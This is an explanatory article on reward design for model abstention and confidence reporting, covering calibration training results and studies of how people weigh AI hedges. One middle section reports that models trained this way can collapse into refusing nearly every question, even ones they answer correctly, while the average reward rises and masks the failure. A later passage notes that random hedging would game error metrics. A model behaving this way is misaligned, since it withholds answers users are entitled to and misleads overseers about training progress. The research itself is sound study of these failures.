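Binary training almost eliminated abstention. Ternary training halved the errors but also reduced correct answers by 3.7 points. If the ternary model would otherwise have answered like the binary one, only about 16% of the answers it withheld would have been right. On the same assumption, the model was about 8 times as likely to abstain when its answer would have been wrong as when it would have been right, and about twice as likely to answer when it was right as when it was wrong. A penalty of 1 therefore leaves most of the asymmetry between the two reports in place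 here, as it did on MATH.

Changing the reward for abstaining changes how confident a model must be before answering is the better choice. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being right is above (1 + r) ÷ 2. Wei and colleagues tried r at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which puts the cutoff at 25%, 50% and 75%. As r increased, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. Right answers barely changed between the first two settings, then dropped from 56.6% to 50.5% at the third.

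The researchers also tried to identify in advance what the model didn't know. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, labelled the question as unknown if none was right, and gave a full point for abstaining on it. This did slightly worse than the plain ternary reward. They suggest the labels went out of date as the model learned.

### When a model stops answering

In the logic-puzzle experiment, the model with λ at 20 learned to abstain on every puzzle. With that penalty for wrong answers, a model that answers everything and gets 84% right averages −2.36 points per puzzle (0.84 − 20 × 0.16), so abstaining immediately raises its score by a large amount. The λ = 10 model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but by step 300 that figure had fallen back to about 10%.

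The λ = 10 medical model also abstained on over 99% of questions. Mohamadi and colleagues find this consistent with its 91% threshold for answering, since no medical model was right in more than 87% of its answers. The threshold may not fully explain the abstention, though. By the yardstick calculation, the λ = 0 model is right about 94% of the time on the 225 questions that the λ = 5 model usually answered, so a model that kept answering those would have earned slightly more reward than one that always abstained.

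Collapse can also happen with a small penalty. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with the same ternary reward as TruthRL. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every reply then scored 0, so no reply beat its group's average and learning stopped.

Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these outnumber the other groups that can teach a model when to abstain. In a group of eight replies, six wrong and two "I don't know", the abstentions get an advantage of +1.7 and the wrong answers −0.6. Making the reward for abstaining smaller doesn't help. As long as abstaining scores better than a wrong answer, dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages exactly the same. The model gets a strong push towards abstaining on questions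 it might have learned to answer.

The same division can also erase the effect of the penalty's size. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a model that already abstains most of the time. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one answers. If the answer is wrong, its advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. If it is right, its advantage is about +2.6. Training therefore encourages answering whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Even if the developer chose a penalty of 9 so that the model would answer only when it was at least 90% likely to be right, the model learns to guess when that likelihood is between 50% and 90%.

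Group scaling can't be the only cause of collapse, however, because Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues offer a more general explanation. A model can learn only from the answers it still gives. If it answers a question with probability a, the push to change that probability is proportional to

a × (1 − a)

which shrinks to nothing as a approaches zero. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model (a KL penalty), and one might expect it to pull the model back. But its pull contains the same factor and fades at the same time.

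They prove that a model can drift into abstaining on almost every question under three main conditions. The model must be able to choose to abstain, answering everything must lose points on average, and different questions must share the same internal machinery for deciding whether to answer. Because of this sharing, learning to abstain on hard questions also makes the model abstain more on easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, so a developer who watches only the reward will think that training is going well.

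Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of hard and easy factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. The model had to begin each reply with either an answer token or a refusal token. On 500 held-out questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so its refusals no longer indicated whether it knew the answer.

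The silence on easy questions came from the reward signal on the hard ones. In a control run where the researchers removed that signal from the hard questions only, the median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 100%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, stayed silent for about 6,000 more, and then started answering again. This recovery and that of the λ = 10 puzzle model suggest that the trap is sometimes reversible, although Gao and colleagues call it irreversible.

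Losing points on average by answering everything seems to make collapse possible but not inevitable. Che and colleagues think TruthRL avoided collapse partly because its models probably didn't lose points this way, but that can't explain every run. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B began with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong on CRAG, so answering did lose points on average. After ternary training, it still answered a third of the questions and got about three quarters of those right.

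### Two ways to prevent it

Gao and colleagues still let the model abstain but change when abstaining earns a reward. If any reply in a group is right, their method treats the question as one the model can answer and penalises abstentions as heavily as errors. If none is right, abstaining earns a full point. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a binary reward instead, so that groups containing only errors and abstentions provide no training signal and the model has time to learn.

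| Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 56% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |

KARL recovers some of the right answers lost under the ternary reward, but it also makes more errors. One likely reason is that a single lucky reply marks a question as answerable. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and the group has eight replies, there is a 57% chance that at least one is right. When that happens, KARL penalizes the model for abstaining on a question it gets wrong 90% of the time.

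The opposite collapse is also possible. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining completely. It never recovered in the second stage because there were no abstentions for the new reward to reinforce.

Che and colleagues instead recommend taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, so there is always a report to learn from, and the developer applies a threshold only once the model is in use. With this method and the same mix of questions, the share of questions with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80% for the small model, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But a small added classifier produced the confidence numbers from the model's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have put them into words.

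### Rewarding an accurate number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write its confidence as part of the reply. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier loss, the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome:

Reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − outcome)²

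A model can't gain by misstating its confidence. If its answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier loss is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only if q equals p. At p = 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.29 for stating 99% and 0.30 for stating 40%.

The point for a right answer is essential because, with the Brier loss alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. With the extra point, the expected reward for an honest report is p − p × (1 − p), which equals p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but adding a correctness point to it doesn't guarantee this. An honest 50% would then earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 points for a certainly wrong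 answer given with 0% confidence.

Che and colleagues point out that RLCR still barely rewards a model for improving on questions it nearly always gets wrong, because p² is almost flat near zero. They recommend making the right answer worth more than 1 point, and used 2 in their own experiment.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence to answer. They then tested it on complete HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

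| Training | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | ECE | Six other sets: right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, then a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

In MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this on the six other datasets. On HotpotQA itself, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 93% before training and 100% afterwards. The binary-trained model stated near-total certainty about everything, so its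 AUROC is exactly at chance.

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's calibration error was still 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. Training on mathematics had a similar but weaker effect. On other subjects, AUROC rose from 0.52 with the binary reward to 0.60 with RLCR, and calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.25.

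The improvement came mostly from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the binary-trained model to do this before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis.

### One cutoff or all of them

A ternary reward trains a model to judge which side of a single threshold an answer's chance of being correct falls on. With λ at 1, the model learns to answer without a hedge whether that chance is 51% or 99%, so the reward doesn't train it to distinguish the two.

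The Brier loss covers every confidence threshold at once. Suppose a user keeps an answer if its stated confidence, q, is above a threshold t, loses t points for each wrong answer kept, and loses 1 − t points for each right answer discarded. Apart from scale, a ternary reward with a threshold of t imposes the same penalties. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, the loss is q² ÷ 2 for a wrong answer and (1 − q)² ÷ 2 for a right one, which is half the Brier loss. Training on the Brier loss therefore rewards a model for making its 95% reliable as well as its 20%, and for keeping 60% distinct from both.

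Mohamadi and colleagues trained their own RLCR model on MATH. Because it answers every problem, its doubtful answers can be marked directly and there is no need for a stand-in. These ratios follow from their published results:

| A high report is confidence of at least | High reports right | Low reports right | A low report counts | A high report counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 26% | 22 to 1 against | 1.5 to 1 for |
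| 67% | 93% | 59% | 5.5 to 1 against | 1.8 to 1 for |
| 91% | 94% | 84% | 1.5 to 1 against | 2.1 to 1 for |

The pattern is the same as for the Reinforced Hesitation models, but it required no retraining. The same set of answers produces a strong "unsure" or a somewhat stronger "sure", depending on where the user sets the cutoff between the two.

That flexibility meant fewer right answers when errors were heavily penalized. At the 91% threshold, the RLCR model kept right answers to 42.7% of problems and wrong answers to 2.6%. The model trained specifically for a penalty of 10 got 62.9% right and 2.75% wrong. At a penalty of 1, the two methods were nearly level. The RLCR model also seems to have used only part of the confidence scale. Moving the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, so it can have reported very few values in between. A version tuned by its inventors might do better,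 but a reward that is right for every threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to use the whole scale.

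## How do people weight the two reports, and how should they?

People react much more strongly to a low-confidence report than to a high-confidence one, mainly because they already trust an answer that comes with neither. This is roughly the right pattern for a model like Gemma on trivia, but the right weights depend on the model, the questions and how serious an error would be. Users can estimate these weights by checking a sample of answers.

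### How people react to "certain" and "not confident"

When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of a model's answers, 24 of them (96%) relied on "I am certain it's". About half relied on milder phrases (44% on "I think it's" and 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's"). The published results list "I am not confident, maybe it's" twice, with 8% relying on it in one entry and nobody in the other. Compared with a plain opening, expressing certainty raised reliance by only 3 points on average, from 86% to 89%, while expressing doubt lowered it by 77 points.

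Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether the answer was right. In the first group, answers that sounded certain were always right and answers that sounded doubtful were always wrong, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. In the second group, five of the first 20 answers sounded certain but were wrong. Those players made the right choice in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, even though the wording was by then always reliable. The third group saw five right answers that sounded doubtful, and its score rose from 66% to 98%. At least in these small groups, misplaced certainty hurt players' later choices more than misplaced doubt did.

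In ordinary use, models usually explain their answers, and the explanations can hide their uncertainty. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reports experiments in which 301 people in the US read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

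The researchers also had the models write explanations that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. In the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

However, the matched wording did not help people choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. A report of doubt is of little use to someone with no better source, and most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model's answers. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

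### Do confidence reports improve decisions?

Seeing a model's confidence may not help people make better decisions, even when they can also use a search engine. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US graduates eight hard medical questions, along with model answers that were wrong half the time. Participants who saw no uncertainty information got 66% right. Those who saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each reasoning step or highlighting on uncertain words got 62% to 65% right, and the differences were not statistically significant. The highlighting made people agree with the model more often, and the step-by-step scores made them search the web less. The researchers chose not to adjust the model's scores, and suggest that overconfident scores may be one reason accuracy didn't improve.

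*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much the accuracy of an AI's hedges matters. In the puzzle task, a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 places the one it thinks the person means. The study showed recorded moves to 210 people in the UK and asked whether they would accept each one. Only 36% of the moves were right, and most participants could not see the board.

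| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| A description of the chosen piece added | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| The description, plus hedges when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | 54% |

The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates. In the third row, the researchers knew the right moves, so they could put hedges only on wrong ones. In the fourth row, the hedges depended on a measure of the model's uncertainty that detected errors only slightly better than chance. Compared with the description alone, these hedges reduced acceptance of right moves by about 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7. Participants were only saying what they would do, with nothing at stake, but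 they clearly reacted to hedges even when the hedges were a poor guide to which moves were wrong.

General warnings have a similar weakness. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that telling people about the risks of health chatbots lowered their trust in the chatbots but didn't make them more confident about when to rely on one.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong. When participants could earn money for accuracy, they asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers, but they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people without AI advice.

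### Measuring the two ratios

Since people follow doubt whether or not it is well aimed, they need to find out how good a particular model's doubts are. The simplest way is to check a sample of its answers:

1. Collect questions like the ones you normally ask, and use your normal model, prompt and settings.
2. Sort the answers into high and low reports before checking them. Count an answer without a hedge as high, and count abstentions separately unless you can get the model to answer.
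3. Check every answer against a source you trust, and count the right and wrong answers under each report.

Suppose a user checks 120 answers and gets these invented counts:

| Report | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 87 | 20 | 19% |
| Low | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| All | 90 | 30 | 25% |

The two likelihood ratios are

High report = (87 ÷ 90) ÷ (20 ÷ 30) = 1.45 to 1 in favour of the answer

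Low report = (10 ÷ 30) ÷ (3 ÷ 90) = 10 to 1 against it

If the next questions are like these, the user can read the chance of error from the last column. The ratios are useful when the new questions are easier or harder. Suppose a small random check of a new batch suggests that 90% of the answers are right, which is odds of 9 to 1. A high report raises the odds to about 13 to 1, or a 93% chance of being right. A low report cuts them to 0.9 to 1, or 47%. This calculation assumes that only the base rate has changed. If the model also finds its errors harder to detect, the user will need new ratios.

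The low ratio is much less certain than the high one, because it depends on just three right answers that the model doubted. A standard approximate 95% range comes from multiplying and dividing the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/A + 1/b − 1/B))

where a and b are the wrong and right answers with that report, and A and B are all the wrong and right answers. The range for the high report is 1.1 to 1.9. For the low report it is about 3 to 34, so a doubted answer in the new batch could have anything from a 21% to a 75% chance of being right, even if the 90% base rate is exact.

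If the model had doubted none of its 90 right answers, the user could conclude only that the ratio is probably around 10 to 1 or higher. The calculated ratio would be infinite, but a model that doubts about 3% of its right answers could still produce the same result.

Checking all the low reports but only a random fifth of the high ones, and then counting each checked high report five times, takes fewer checks per low report. If the rates above held, 600 answers would yield 65 low reports for 172 checks, compared with 13 for 120 checks when every answer is checked.

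The answer key needs checking too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions. Automatic grading marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers wrong, but a manual review found that four of these were right and that one question had a disputed answer. A right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, and with so few errors, a handful of grading mistakes can change the ratios considerably.

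### When is an answer worth checking?

A chance of error doesn't settle whether to check an answer. If checking costs C and a missed error costs M, skipping the check costs p × M on average, where p is the chance of error. Checking is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ M

This assumes that a check always finds and fixes the error. If a check works only half the time, the chance of error has to be twice as high to justify checking.

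Gemma's trivia answers were wrong about 18% of the time after "sure" (a "yes" in its self-check), 84% after "unsure" (a "no") and 24.5% overall. If missing an error is as bad as doing five checks, an answer is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 20%, so only the "unsure" answers need checking. If missing an error is as bad as doing ten checks, the threshold is 10% and every answer needs checking. The table shows the total loss under each policy for 1,000 answers, measured in checks.

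| Cost of a missed error | Check if the chance of error is above | Check nothing | Check only "unsure" | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 checks | 50% | 490 | 427 | 1,000 |
| 5 checks | 20% | 1,225 | 928 | 1,000 |
| 10 checks | 10% | 2,450 | 1,763 | 1,000 |

If missing an error is as bad as doing two checks, someone without the reports would check nothing, and the low report identifies the 93 answers worth checking. If missing an error is as bad as doing five checks, they would check everything, because the 24.5% chance of error is above the threshold for checking. The high report then makes checking unnecessary by lowering the chance of error to just below that threshold. So a weak report can matter more than a strong one when the chance of error is already close to the threshold.

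Gemma's reports affect the decision to check an answer only if missing an error is between about 1.2 and 5.4 times as bad as doing a check. Below that range, even the doubted answers aren't worth checking, and above it, even the "sure" ones are. The reports help most when a missed error is about four times as bad as a check, where they reduce the total loss from checks and missed errors by 23%.

Near the threshold, the user also needs a precise estimate of the error rate for high reports. In the sample of 120 answers, 19% of the high reports were wrong, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 27%, so the user can't tell whether it is below a 20% threshold.

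Many people have a fixed amount of time for checking. Someone with time to check 93 of every 1,000 answers would find 78 errors by checking Gemma's "unsure" answers, compared with about 23 by picking answers at random.

### Why the weights don't transfer

A user can't apply these ratios across subjects, because the same hedge can mean something different in each. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often seven models were right when they used a given phrase, on seven sets of questions. In one set, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 of those times, or 65%. Estimates like this were off by an average of 8 percentage points for new questions from the same set and 18 points for questions from other sets.

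Some of that difference comes from the base rate, since phrases tended to be more accurate on sets where the model did better overall. A likelihood ratio would remove that part. But the phrases' accuracy rankings also changed between sets, with an average correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. Within one set, ranking phrases by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so the ratios changed too. Rare phrases could change rank by chance, but the correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases that appeared at least 100 times.

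Numbers from one model also don't carry over to another. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of those it rated 100. Changing the rating scale also means measuring the ratios again, because all seven models in one of their tests gave more informative ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100.

Even a small change of wording can move an answer between the low-confidence and high-confidence groups. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in equivalent ways, such as asking for the chance that the answer was wrong instead of right. The reported confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers. If a model reports low confidence on only a tenth of its answers, that many crossings could replace much of the low group.

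The wording of the answer has a similar effect. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), five open-weight models rated their confidence in trivia answers that the researchers supplied. Replacing one accepted form of a right answer with another raised confidence by 11 points on average. The models rated right answers only about 6 points higher than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they rated the right answer lower.

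Kim and Kang also measured the average probability that the models assigned to the words of their own answers. It was 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that originally produced it. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore reject most answers in one setting and accept most of them in the other. Kim and Kang recommend setting any threshold with the same prompt that people will use in practice, and the same advice applies to likelihood ratios.

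### Asking the model again

A user can get a second signal by asking the same question several times and seeing whether the answers agree. This works best for catching guesses. If a model picks at random from 20 plausible dates, there is a 1 in 8,000 chance that three more attempts will all match the first. But if it has learned a wrong date and gives it 90% of the time, there is a 73% chance that three more attempts will all repeat the error.

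Meyer and colleagues found that agreement among three extra answers separated right from wrong answers well above chance, with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude. The models' stated confidence did much better, at 0.96 and 0.94. All three extra answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude's eight. Full agreement could therefore multiply the odds that an answer was right by at most 2.25 for DeepSeek and 4 for Claude, even if every right answer had received it. These figures are rough because the models made only 17 errors in total.

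Asking again is more valuable when stated confidence is nearly useless, as it was for Apple's small on-device model.

The two signals often miss the same errors, so multiplying the ratio for "sure" by the ratio for agreement is risky. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable improvement from averaging the signals. It is safer to treat each combination, such as "sure, and all the answers agree" or "sure, but they differ", as a separate report and count the right and wrong answers under each. The second group may be small enough to check in full.

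People can make the same mistake when they combine a model's judgment with their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, describes earlier research in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and ignored how much those predictions overlapped with what they already knew. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

### The case against trusting only doubt

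Always believing a model's doubts and ignoring its certainty throws away good answers and leads to unnecessary checks. When nearly all of a model's answers are right, most of the ones it doubts can be right too, so discarding them does more harm than good. In the example where a missed error is as bad as five checks, ignoring "sure" means checking all 1,000 answers instead of 93.

Blaming a model only for its unhedged errors would also reward developers for adding hedges at random. Gemma makes 167 unhedged errors per 1,000 trivia answers. If its developer added a hedge to a random half of its unhedged answers, that number would fall to about 84, but the model would be no better at recognising its mistakes.

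Some users might even respond well to such a change. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One version always gave advice, while the other sometimes declined and told users that it advised selectively. The abstentions were random, and the quality of the advice was the same in both versions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective adviser's advice, while those who didn't tended to accept less.

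Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to the smaller number of recommendations they had to weigh against their own judgment. The advice in the experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. If a model makes mistakes, random abstention could lead the same people to accept more of them.

Comparing the ratios before and after a model changes how it hedges would reveal random hedging, which makes a low-confidence report weaker evidence without making a high-confidence report stronger evidence.
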